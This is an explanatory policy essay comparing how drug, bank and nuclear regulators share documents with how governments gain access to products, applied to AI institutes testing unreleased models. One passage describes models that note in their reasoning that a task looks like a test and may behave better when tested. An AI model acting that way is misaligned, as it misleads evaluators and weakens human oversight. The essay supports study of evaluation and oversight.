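# Sharing Documents About a Product Versus Granting Access to the Product: Regulatory Precedents and Unreleased AI Models

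## What is the difference between sharing a document about a product and giving access to it?

Regulators in different countries often have to judge the same product, and many exchange confidential files about it. For example, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had confidentiality arrangements since 2003, under which they can share unredacted commercially confidential documents. If an FDA reviewer wants to know why the EMA had doubts about a new drug's effect on the liver, a colleague there can send the assessment report without sending any of the drug.

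An AI institute, a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence, may instead ask a company for a log-in to a model that nobody outside the company has used, so that the institute's staff can ask the model questions and study the answers. If the company agrees, the institute can use the product for as long as the log-in works.

Sending the report is document exchange, in which one authority gives another confidential written material about a product but not the product. Providing the log-in is product access, in which an authority can itself run, query, inspect or hold the product. Drug regulators built their cooperation, and the legal promises behind it, around documents. AI institutes have begun to want product access, and it is unclear how much the drug regulators' practice helps them.

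### What is in the files

A company that wants to sell a drug submits a dossier for the regulator to base its decision on. The dossier contains the trial results, the chemistry of the compound and a description of how the factory makes it. The regulator's experts study the dossier and write an assessment report, which explains how they interpret the evidence and what concerns remain. Inspectors write an inspection report after visiting a site, and might record, for example, that a vial-filling plant has gaps in its cleaning records.

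The documents that regulators share can be very sensitive. EMA says it exchanges material with the FDA including applications, inspection reports and data on side effects, and a further arrangement lets the FDA send full inspection reports that include manufacturers' trade secrets. Each agency relies on the other's confidentiality commitment, a written promise not to disclose the non-public information it receives. The commitment is mainly meant to prevent a recipient from passing the material on.

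Documents about AI can be exchanged, because AI developers write comparable papers and an institute's write-up of its own tests is roughly equivalent to an assessment report. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) to document certain information and supply it to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

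### What is in the model

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer arrives at through training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the software to run them has a copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. It calls a model closed if outsiders can reach it only through a controlled interface, and open if anyone can download the weights. An unreleased model is one that its developer has not made generally available, although selected partners may already be using it.

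Outside evaluators usually test a closed model through query access, which means they send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Some evaluators see more than the outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels.

| Depth | What the evaluator gets | Example |
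|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs, sometimes with the model's written-out reasoning | An evaluator asks for help breaking into a test server and reads the reply |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word; sometimes the chance to train the model further on chosen data | The model refuses, but the evaluator can see that a helpful answer was almost as probable as the refusal |
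| White-box | Full access to the internals, including the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer | The evaluator changes those values partway through, to find out whether a hidden ability appears |

These categories are coarse. Black-box access can mean using the model much as a customer would, or using a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests and has its safety filters switched off. Charnock and colleagues count both as black-box because the evaluator sees only outputs, but losing a log-in to the unrestricted version would be much worse. A developer can also give white-box access without handing over the weights, either by letting outsiders examine the internals through an interface to its own servers or by inviting them to work on its premises.

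Researchers also differ on whether documents belong on this scale. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access to include training data and development documentation. Charnock and colleagues separate information about a model from access to it, and grade the information separately, from minimal to comprehensive. Their approach is more useful for a comparison with drug regulators, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of the other. An institute might have detailed documents but no log-in, or a log-in but little information about how the developer trained the model. The two categories overlap slightly, since Charnock and colleagues list direct access to a model's safety classifiers, the programs that screen its inputs and outputs, under both.

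### Who is asking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is a research organisation within the government. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page, and it tests leading models both before and after their release. Hurel and colleagues report that it tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI cannot require a company to hand over anything. A House of Commons committee said in November 2026 that AISI "is not a regulator", and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI relies on the goodwill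 of the companies, and that its early access has been under threat.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also tests by agreement. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements dating from 2024. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

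The EU AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act covers documents and access in separate articles. Article 91 lets the Office demand documentation, and Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can also commission independent evaluations that extend to source code. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, noted that the Office had legal guarantees of access that bodies elsewhere often lacked, and that such differences could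 make it harder for institutes to share what they learn.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and began testing it in September 2026. Only a limited number of approved partners had been able to use the model since June. A Commission spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and said ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The EU's AI Office had gained the power to demand access five weeks before, which suggests that a government may find it easier to ask for access even when it has a legal right to demand it.

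Many of these institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the new name and reports the UK's appointment as coordinator. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Cooperating on these methods does not require any member to give another access to a model.

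When EMA sends the FDA a report on a medicine, both are regulators with their own powers over companies that want to sell in their markets. AISI, by contrast, has to ask the developer for access to a model, and the developer is usually foreign. The Commons committee notes that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

### Four things a developer may want to keep secret

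People speak of an unreleased model as a secret, but a developer may be protecting up to four separate things.

The weights come first, because whoever copies them has the model for good and can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge.

Someone with a log-in but not the model's weights can still use the model, for example to find flaws in a bank's software. When a developer is withholding a model because of what it can do, the ability to use it may matter as much as the weights.

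Another secret is how the developer built the model: its size and design, the make-up of its training data, how the developer filtered that data, and the thresholds at which the safety filters act. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could copy a developer's data curation methods if it described them fully, and that attackers could exploit details of the safeguards.

Last, the developer may not want anyone to know that the model exists or what it can do. If an institute tells a foreign colleague that an unreleased model has broken into a well-defended network without help, the colleague learns that the model exists and that a model can do this, which a rival company would also want to know.

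A report can reveal that a model exists, what it can do, and how it was built, but it cannot give readers the weights or let them use the model. For example, someone who learns from a 200-page report that a model finds software flaws still cannot ask the model to find one.

A model's weights are a computer file, so a developer could in principle attach them to a report. But a recipient who can run that file has received the product, whatever the covering letter calls it. Whether something is a document or the product therefore depends on what the recipient can do with it, not on whether it is information or a physical good such as pills or steel.

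A report can also contain samples of the model's output. Charnock and colleagues note that transcripts of a developer's internal tests might include hazardous details about particular pathogens or about weaknesses in the safeguards. A leaked transcript of that kind could do real harm, but the harm would come from the answers already in it, and the reader could not get the model to produce more.

The hardest objection to this distinction is that a document fully describing a model's design, data and training methods might let a rich competitor build something close to the original. The competitor would still have to obtain the computing power and train the model, so the document would reduce the work needed without giving access to the original. How much it reduced the work would depend on its level of detail, which its author controls.

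Documents are manageable largely because the author settles the contents before sending them and can cut them down almost to nothing. For example, when METR, an independent evaluator, tested an OpenAI model, the company supplied an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. With a log-in, the person asking the questions decides what comes out, and the developer cannot review it all beforehand. But the developer can switch off a log-in, whereas it cannot take back what someone has learned from a report. A copy of the model's weights has both drawbacks, because the holder can ask it anything and the developer cannot take it back.

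Access also leaves gaps in oversight. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is following the developer's instruction to stay silent. A document containing the developer's standing instructions to the model may show which. Martino Lena complains more broadly that developers decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. But people who rely on documents depend on whoever wrote them. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside evaluators often receive information they cannot verify, and that testing a model directly can reveal dangerous abilities its developer missed.

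An institute that wants to check a developer's claims independently therefore has reason to ask for access to the model, which is one of the two secrets that no report could have revealed. Drug regulators developed their commitments, habits of trust and rules on passing material along for cases in which the product itself was not handed over. It is an open question which parts of those arrangements still work when the secret is the product.

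## What do drug, financial and nuclear regulators exchange, and why have documents been enough?

Drug regulators have detailed written rules on what they may send each other. These rules would apply, for example, if an American company developed a cancer drug, ran trials in a dozen countries, and wanted to sell it in both the United States and the European Union.

### One drug file

A company that applies to both the FDA and EMA sends each of them its trial data, so EMA does not depend on the FDA for the dossier. But EMA lacks the FDA's own work, such as its inspectors' findings at the factory and at the clinics that ran the trials. *Comparison of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Processes for Marketing Applications* (Ayalew, Ning and colleagues, 2022) examined 55 applications from 2009 to 2015 in which both agencies received the same trial data. The agencies carried out 433 inspections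 of trial doctors, sponsors and contractors in 47 countries. Four-fifths of the inspections were at sites that only one agency inspected, so the other had to rely on that agency to learn what the inspectors had seen.

Regulators start exchanging information long before a company applies for approval. EMA's published list of shared material starts with requests for scientific advice and also covers plans for testing a drug in children and later applications to change the product. It does not include drug samples. Staff also talk to each other in "clusters", standing groups of experts on a subject such as cancer. EMA's *EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation* reports 31 of them.

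By default, US rules give a foreign official no more right to the FDA's files than any member of the public. As an exception, a regulation reproduced by FindLaw lets the FDA release a company's confidential commercial information to a foreign counterpart that has promised in writing to protect it. The company must also agree in writing, or the FDA must decide that the disclosure would serve public health. The FDA may send manufacturing trade secrets abroad only if the company expressly authorises it in writing. The one exception is for a foreign scientist visiting the FDA for a joint review or training, who may read such secrets on the premises if the work requires it, while the FDA keeps physical control of them.

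This kept the European side from receiving the full text of inspection reports. A report on the cancer drug's factory, for example, might say at what temperature and in what order the company combines the ingredients. The arrangements in place since 2003 did not allow a complete exchange, according to EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017). In August 2017 the two sides signed a new commitment, which draws on a separate US law that lets the FDA share certain trade secrets with foreign governments. Once the FDA's Commissioner had certified that EMA and the European Commission's health department had the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect such secrets, the FDA could send full reports.

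The FDA's published text sets out what the Europeans promised in return. They may use trade secrets from factory inspections only for civil, regulatory purposes. They must tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament tries to obtain the material, unless doing so would harm the inquiry. The commitment creates no rights or obligations under international law, and FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing* explains that such a commitment never requires either side to share anything. The main sanction is that an agency that leaks information may receive no more of it.

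National authorities in the EU also inspect factories, so EMA is usually not the only European agency that reads the FDA's documents. If the French medicines agency needs an FDA report, EMA may share the trade secrets in it only if the French agency has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. EMA must tell the French agency that the material is a trade secret and promptly inform the FDA that it has shared it. The FDA does not have to approve each transfer, but it decides in advance which authorities can qualify and knows which ones have received its secrets. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reported that this meant the FDA had to sign a commitment with each EU country in turn.

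FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) also sets out a procedure for leaks. A foreign agency must report a suspected leak within a day of discovering it. The FDA asks the agency to have the unauthorised recipient destroy or return every copy, to obtain written confirmation, and to notify the company whose information it was. Meanwhile, the FDA can stop sharing information and may propose ending the confidentiality commitment.

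### Paperwork in place of a test

Once the cancer drug is on sale, documents can also replace a test of the drug itself. Each batch of a medicine entering the EU normally needs a laboratory check, for which a specialist called the qualified person is responsible. Since July 2019, the qualified person has been able to skip this check for most human medicines made in the United States.

The waiver is part of an agreement on factory inspections, whose current version is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017). Each side accepts the other's inspection documents for factories on the other's territory, which the agreement defines as relying on the documents' factual findings. An authority that receives a request for a document about a marketed product has 30 days to send it. A batch can enter the EU without a new test if it was made in the United States, the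 required checks took place there, and a signed certificate confirms that it meets the terms of its approval.

The waiver removes only the second test, because somebody in the United States has already tested the batch. Relying on the paperwork saves work and money. It does not protect a secret, because the importer has the medicine in its warehouse and could test it at any time.

Regulators took a long time to trust this paperwork. The EU and the United States signed a first agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented the part on medicines, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Under the 2017 version, the FDA assessed each EU country's authorities separately. Each authority had to supply the report of an audit that the FDA could attend as an observer, four of its own inspection reports, training files for the inspectors who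 wrote them, and a questionnaire on conflicts of interest. The waiver could not start until the FDA had recognised all the authorities for human medicines. Slovakia's was the last, on 11 July 2019. The equivalent waiver for veterinary medicines did not start until 29 May 2026.

The trust still has limits. Recognised authorities in the EU face a new audit every five to six years. Either side can reject a document that contains serious inconsistencies or, after giving notice, send its own inspectors. The arrangement still excludes vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma, and advanced therapies such as gene and cell treatments, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*.

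### A bank and a reactor

A bank that operates in several countries has several supervisors, and each sees only part of the business. For example, examiners at the New York State Department of Financial Services might find that the local branch of a large German bank keeps poor records of its riskiest loans. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the bank as a whole, can request the finding under its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the department. The ECB must explain why it wants the information, and the department replies in writing.

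The ECB may use the finding only for supervision, and it needs New York's written consent before showing it to anyone else. New York has consented in advance for one group, the national supervisors in the euro area's system, if they need the finding to supervise the same bank. The ECB must notify New York each month of what it has passed to them. The supervisors share information about the bank, while the loans, computer systems and customers' money stay with the bank. The ECB can also arrange to inspect the branch, normally with at least a month's notice, and New York decides whether its own staff take part.

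Nuclear regulators have shared the work of reviewing a reactor design. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed in 2019 to cooperate on small reactors, including GE-Hitachi's BWRX-300. In one case, according to both regulators, GE-Hitachi sent them the same technical report on the reactor building and its containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material, and their staff reviewed it jointly. The CNSC lists five joint reports on the reactor, covering subjects from building methods to fuel.

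Canada's assessment of an application to build the reactor took 26 months instead of the typical 32. Beth Vary, a CNSC director, attributed the six-month reduction to the collaboration, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. The CNSC had earlier reviewed more than 200 documents at GE-Hitachi's request, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 completes first two phases of design review*.

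The NRC also gave the Canadian regulator the computer codes it uses to analyse fuel for boiling water reactors, along with the training its own staff receive, according to ANS's *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too*. Canadian staff could therefore run their own analyses as well as read about the NRC's. GE-Hitachi kept control of its design. The exchange did not include a reactor, because the Canadian regulator was deciding whether to allow anyone to build one. Someone who stole the drawings would still need a site, fuel and large amounts of steel to build and run a reactor.

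### Would an unreleased model meet the same conditions?

Documents were enough in these cases partly because their readers knew the writers' methods. FDA and EMA inspectors look for similar things when they visit a clinical trial. Ayalew and colleagues found that the median time from application to final inspection report was 232 days at the FDA and 204 at EMA. They also cite a companion study in which the two agencies reported comparable findings at sites they both inspected. Ayalew and colleagues' sample was small and ends in 2015, but their results support the idea that a reader at one agency can interpret the other's report.

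The results of testing an AI model depend much more on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a test server on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18 percent for a team that makes ten attempts and 98 percent for a team that makes 200. The two teams would probably report different results even if both were honest.

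A reader can allow for differences in the number of attempts if each report states it, but it is much harder to allow for a method that the testers never thought of. They may have given the model poor tools, or stopped at a refusal that a little more training would have removed. In that case, a report that the model could not do a task shows only that this team did not get the model to do it. Drug trials have a related weakness, since a trial with a thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in ten thousand. But a statistician can calculate how rare a side effect must be for a trial of that size to be likely to miss it, and nobody can do the same for an untried way of prompting a model.

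An institute can rely more confidently on a foreign report that a model is dangerous than on one that it is not. If a log shows the model breaking into a server, the reader does not need to know whether the testers could have tried harder.

AI institutes also have less basis for judging each other's work. The FDA read the reports and training files of Slovakia's factory inspectors before relying on them. The AI institutes' international network has so far produced guidance that falls well short of a system for auditing one another.

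A tablet dissolves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model may respond to being tested. Some models have noted in their written reasoning that a task looked like a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a report can describe the test results accurately and still mislead readers about how the model behaves elsewhere. An institute with direct access to the model could test it in a more realistic setting, but the model might recognise that test too, so access would reduce the problem without solving it.

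Relying on documents also requires the product on sale to be the one that someone assessed. South Africa's medicines regulator, which inherited a backlog of about 16,000 applications, did a shorter review of some new drugs when it had an unredacted assessment report from another regulator, usually EMA. This was legitimate only if the medicine was identical in all essential respects to the one the other regulator had approved. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023) found that checking such a drug's chemistry and manufacture took a median of 125 days, against 284 for a full review. The study compared applications that came with a usable report to applications that did not, so the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways.

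For a medicine, the approved specification defines the product, a batch certificate confirms that a batch matches it, and the company must apply again to change the product. An AI developer, however, may keep training a model until shortly before release, and may change the safety filters and standing instructions after that. A report that an institute receives in June about a version tested in April may therefore describe a model that nobody will use.

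A model is easier to identify than a medicine in one respect, because the developer can compute a fingerprint of the weights file, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone changes the file. If the fingerprint in the report matches that of the released file, the weights are the same. The fingerprint does not cover the filters and instructions around the model unless the developer includes them, and an institute without access has to take the developer's word that the fingerprints match.

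The closest pharmaceutical equivalent to an unreleased model is an investigational medicine, which a company is still testing in patients. The EU–US inspection agreement does not yet cover these medicines, perhaps partly because the FDA does not routinely inspect their manufacture. Documents can still work for unfinished products, since EMA lists investigational medicines as covered under the EU's agreement with Switzerland and, except for the earliest trials, under its agreement with Australia.

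Redaction was useful to drug regulators because a company's secrets are usually confined to particular passages, so an official can black out a mixing temperature and leave the rest of the inspection report readable. The 2017 commitment shows that redaction also had a drawback, because the regulators wanted full reports so they could base decisions on each other's findings. Officials could redact a report on an AI model in the same way, though they could not redact a log-in to the model. The most sensitive passage in such a report may be the exact wording that got around the safeguards. Without it, a foreign institute can still learn that the safeguards failed, but it cannot repeat the test on a later version or judge whether the method was easy to find.

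The drug, bank and nuclear regulators all had their own power over the company, so they never depended entirely on another regulator's documents. In the 2017 commitment, the European side certified that it had the authority to obtain the same trade secrets about factories by other means. An EU authority that doubts an FDA report can visit the factory itself, and a company that refuses to answer EMA's questions may be unable to sell its drug in Europe. The EU AI Office has comparable powers, but AISI does not. If it doubts a foreign institute's report on an American model, it cannot make the institute or the developer answer its questions.

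A leaked drug file can do serious commercial damage, and the FDA's staff guide warns that the owner may sue and that employees may face criminal penalties. But a rival that learned how to make the cancer drug would still need a factory, trials or other evidence, and a regulator's approval before selling it. The rival would also have to explain where its method came from. Most leaked reports about a model would do similarly limited harm, whereas a thief with a log-in or a copy of the weights could use the model without such delays.

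Reports about models are therefore still reasonably safe to exchange, but the institute receiving one has less reason to believe it is complete and may have no power to investigate further.

### How much a good report could do

Institutes could remove many of these weaknesses by reporting how many attempts the testers made, which tools they gave the model, how much time and money they spent, and whether the safety filters were on. They could also include the model's fingerprint and enough of the transcripts for readers to see whether the model had detected that it was being tested. This information would let a foreign institute judge how far to trust a negative result, and most of it would reveal little about how the developer built the model.

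The drug regulators' experience suggests that a report can be valuable without covering every question. South Africa's regulator still made its own decisions, but it could concentrate on local questions, such as whether a drug would keep in the country's climate. An AI institute could likewise accept a foreign finding on hacking ability and spend its own time on how the model behaves in its national language. Even public documents can help. *Reliance into Action* recommends that regulators relying on an EMA approval start from the factory's certificate, the approval letter and EMA's public assessment report, alongside the company's dossier.

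Regulators can ask each other to fill gaps in a report. Under the EU–US agreement, an authority can ask its counterpart to carry out a new inspection, giving its reasons and the precise issues to examine. The counterpart has 15 days to say whether it will. If it declines, the first authority may inspect the factory itself. AI institutes could adopt the same request and deadline without any new access to a model, but an institute with no legal powers could not insist on its own inspection after a refusal. Institutes could also adopt the FDA's arrangement for visiting scientists, which would let a foreign colleague read the most sensitive transcripts in the office that holds them.

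Defenders of reports can also argue that immature standards are a temporary problem, since drug regulators failed to make their 1998 agreement work but succeeded two decades later. AI institutes may not have that long. The FDA needed about 20 months to get from the first recognitions in November 2017 to the last, and a developer may release several models in that time. Institutes could start more narrowly, for example by accepting each other's results on a few tests after they have all run those tests on the same public model and compared the results.

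Even with better reports, the foreign institute would still depend on what the other institute's testers thought to try. Testers often choose their next question based on the model's last answer, especially if that answer was odd. Someone reading the transcript months later may notice the same odd answer, but would have to ask the other institute to follow it up, and that institute may no longer have access to the model.

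## When have governments been given the product itself?

Governments have sometimes sought access to a product as well as documents about it. European states test vials of vaccine in their own laboratories. From 2010, engineers with British security clearance studied the source code of a Chinese company's telecoms equipment. An American market regulator sought easier access to the programs that trading firms run, but eventually gave up. Norway and the United Kingdom rehearsed how foreign inspectors might check a nuclear warhead without learning how it works.

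Two problems kept coming up. The owner wanted to stop the examiners from leaving with more than they needed, and the examiners wanted proof that they had the real product.

### Vaccine samples

Before a company sells a batch of vaccine in the EU, a state laboratory normally tests samples from it. Sciensano, the Belgian public health institute, says EU directives let member states require this for vaccines, other immunological medicines, and medicines made from human plasma. The EU–US waiver of batch testing does not cover these products. The network of official laboratories that do this work dates to 1994, according to Keitel's *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality*. Keitel wrote the paper as director of EDQM, the European body that coordinates the network.

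QbD Group's *Market release of vaccines* describes how the manufacturer fills the vials, takes samples before packaging, tests some itself and sends others to an official laboratory. The manufacturer also draws up a protocol containing records of the batch. The laboratory tests the vials, reviews the documents and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2023), Germany's vaccine regulator, explains that every batch needs its own certificate. According to EDQM (2021), the procedure did not delay Covid-19 vaccines.

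Only one laboratory needs the vials, because once one member state has released a batch, Sciensano notes, the others must recognise the decision. EDQM's (2024) procedure includes standard certificate forms. If the Belgian laboratory tests a batch, a regulator in Portugal can rely on the certificate without needing access to the vials.

A laboratory that has the product can also look for things the company's dossier did not cover. The network's laboratories have been measuring nitrosamines, contaminants that may damage DNA, in medicines already on the market. A presentation by EDQM (2025) lists other examples, such as emergency tests after patients have bad reactions and the analysis of suspected fakes.

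A vial of a drug shows fairly little about how to make more of it. A chemist can measure the active ingredient, check for bacteria and, for a simple drug, work out the structure of the molecule, which the company's patents usually disclose anyway. But the vial does not show how hot the company ran each step of the long manufacturing process, what it filtered out along the way or which earlier attempts failed.

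For some vaccines, the company grows the ingredients in living cells that stay at the factory. Samples of other vaccines reveal more. A well-equipped laboratory can read the whole RNA sequence of a Covid-19 vaccine from a few leftover drops. The company loses that secret, but the laboratory would still have to learn how to wrap the RNA in fat droplets of the right size, millions of doses at a time. A vaccine made of live, weakened virus is the hardest to protect from copying, because a virologist can grow more virus from a single vial, but would then have to show that the new virus was still weak enough to be safe.

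With a model's weights, by contrast, having the product is enough to make another.

The laboratories could also be relaxed about secrecy because the company was about to sell identical vials to the public. Testing uses up the samples, and a thief who stole a box would have a few dozen doses. The manufacturer picks the vials, which is a weakness because a dishonest one could send unusually good ones. The laboratories can check for this later, since they also test medicines sampled from the market.

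### Huawei's source code

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, has supplied equipment to Britain's main telecoms operators. The government worried that flaws in this equipment, accidental or deliberate, might let someone spy on a network or shut it down. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Staff there examined the equipment and its source code, the text programmers write to create software.

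The centre belonged to Huawei and its staff were Huawei employees, so strictly speaking the company gave its source code to another part of itself. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" in a report published by the UK Government (2013), and wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The committee had at first assumed that GCHQ ran the centre.

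The UK National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (December 2013), rejected the change. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone it did not employ. The review also cited a risk that taxpayers would become liable if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. It recommended instead that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that an oversight board commission a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

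The protection came from vetted staff and a secure building. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes 38 staff, who needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort, typically for six months, until their clearance came through, and the centre removed one who failed vetting. When the centre moved in 2018, government and Huawei security teams both had to approve the new building, and Huawei accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Oversight board members could not copy or disclose confidential information without its owner's written consent.

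These precautions slowed the work during the pandemic because staff could do their core tasks only inside the building. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and 24 in 2020.

Through access, the government learned things that Huawei's own documents would not have shown. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, including default passwords and weak encryption. Huawei had made secure coding standards compulsory, but its programmers often did not follow them. In 2016 the centre had reported that Huawei kept poor track of the versions of its code and tools. Huawei rejected those findings, but later work by the centre and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, confirmed them. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

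#### Was it the same code?

Network equipment runs a binary, a string of ones and zeros that a build process produces from source code. An engineer in Banbury could read every line of the source code and still learn nothing reliable about a base station in Leeds if Huawei had built that station's binary from different code.

The remedy was a check called binary equivalence, to confirm that the source code the centre had reviewed was the code in use. The centre would build the product from that source code and compare its binary with the one Huawei had shipped. The two could differ, but the engineers had to be able to explain any difference, such as a date stamp.

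The check works only if the same source reliably produces the same binary, and Huawei's build process did not allow this. Some of its tools gave different results depending on the computer's settings. The virtual machines on which Huawei built its products often contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number sometimes differed. The centre had managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could deploy that version because it depended on other software versions that they did not have.

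The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2019 that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. A year later the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020). The board still called the matching "a bespoke project" because Huawei did it specially for those products rather than as part of its ordinary build process. Huawei promised to provide this matching for every officially released carrier product sold in Britain from December 2020.

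Huawei also maintained several versions of the same product. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this and concluded that the centre could not benefit from analysis done in other countries. Relying on foreign test reports about software is therefore risky, because even an excellent report may describe a different version of the product.

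#### Who controlled the access?

Huawei's ownership of the centre had practical consequences. The centre was part of Huawei's British company, so when the United States put that company on a trade blacklist in 2019, the centre had trouble buying the tools it needed to examine Huawei's products. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate subsidiary to solve the problem. Huawei's letter delegating control of staff and money to the centre's managing director lapsed that December, and Huawei renewed it late. Six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested that year arrived after the agreed deadline, although the board judged that this did no harm.

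A contractual dispute in 2020 also limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that the NCSC alone must be able to decide this. The auditors, Ernst & Young, nevertheless found that the controls on the centre's independence had worked. The centre, which Huawei owned, normally reported flaws to the company, the operators and the NCSC at the same time. In 2019, however, it delayed giving Huawei the details of a nationally significant flaw so that Britain could reduce the danger first.

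The NCSC regarded the steady discovery of defects as a sign that the arrangement was working. It did work for detection, but finding the defects did not make Huawei a better manufacturer. In 2021 the board acknowledged that Huawei had fixed many faults but reported no overall improvement in the quality of its software. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, after American sanctions led the company to redesign its products and the NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for some of them. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) set a deadline of the end of 2027 for the removal.

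Less is known about the centre's later work. The government has not published a board report since 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government announced in June 2024 that the oversight committee had ended.

### The source code of trading firms

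Many firms let computer programs decide when to buy and sell futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. In December 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed rules to make automated trading safer. The proposal included risk controls for traders and a rule about source code. A firm would have had to keep its code in a repository, with a record of changes, and make it available to the CFTC and the Department of Justice without a subpoena, according to lawyers from Crow & Cushing writing in Markets Media.

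The regulator understandably wanted this access so that, if prices collapsed for ten minutes, its staff could read the programs that had been selling and find out why. A firm's written description of its strategy might leave out the mistake that caused the collapse, especially if the firm did not know about it.

The trading firms saw the proposal as a threat to their business. Crowell's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) explains that the code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset and most closely guarded secret. A rival who read it could copy the strategy, or work out when the program would buy and buy first. The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which the firm could challenge. The proposal would have removed the chance to challenge and given criminal prosecutors the same access as market supervisors.

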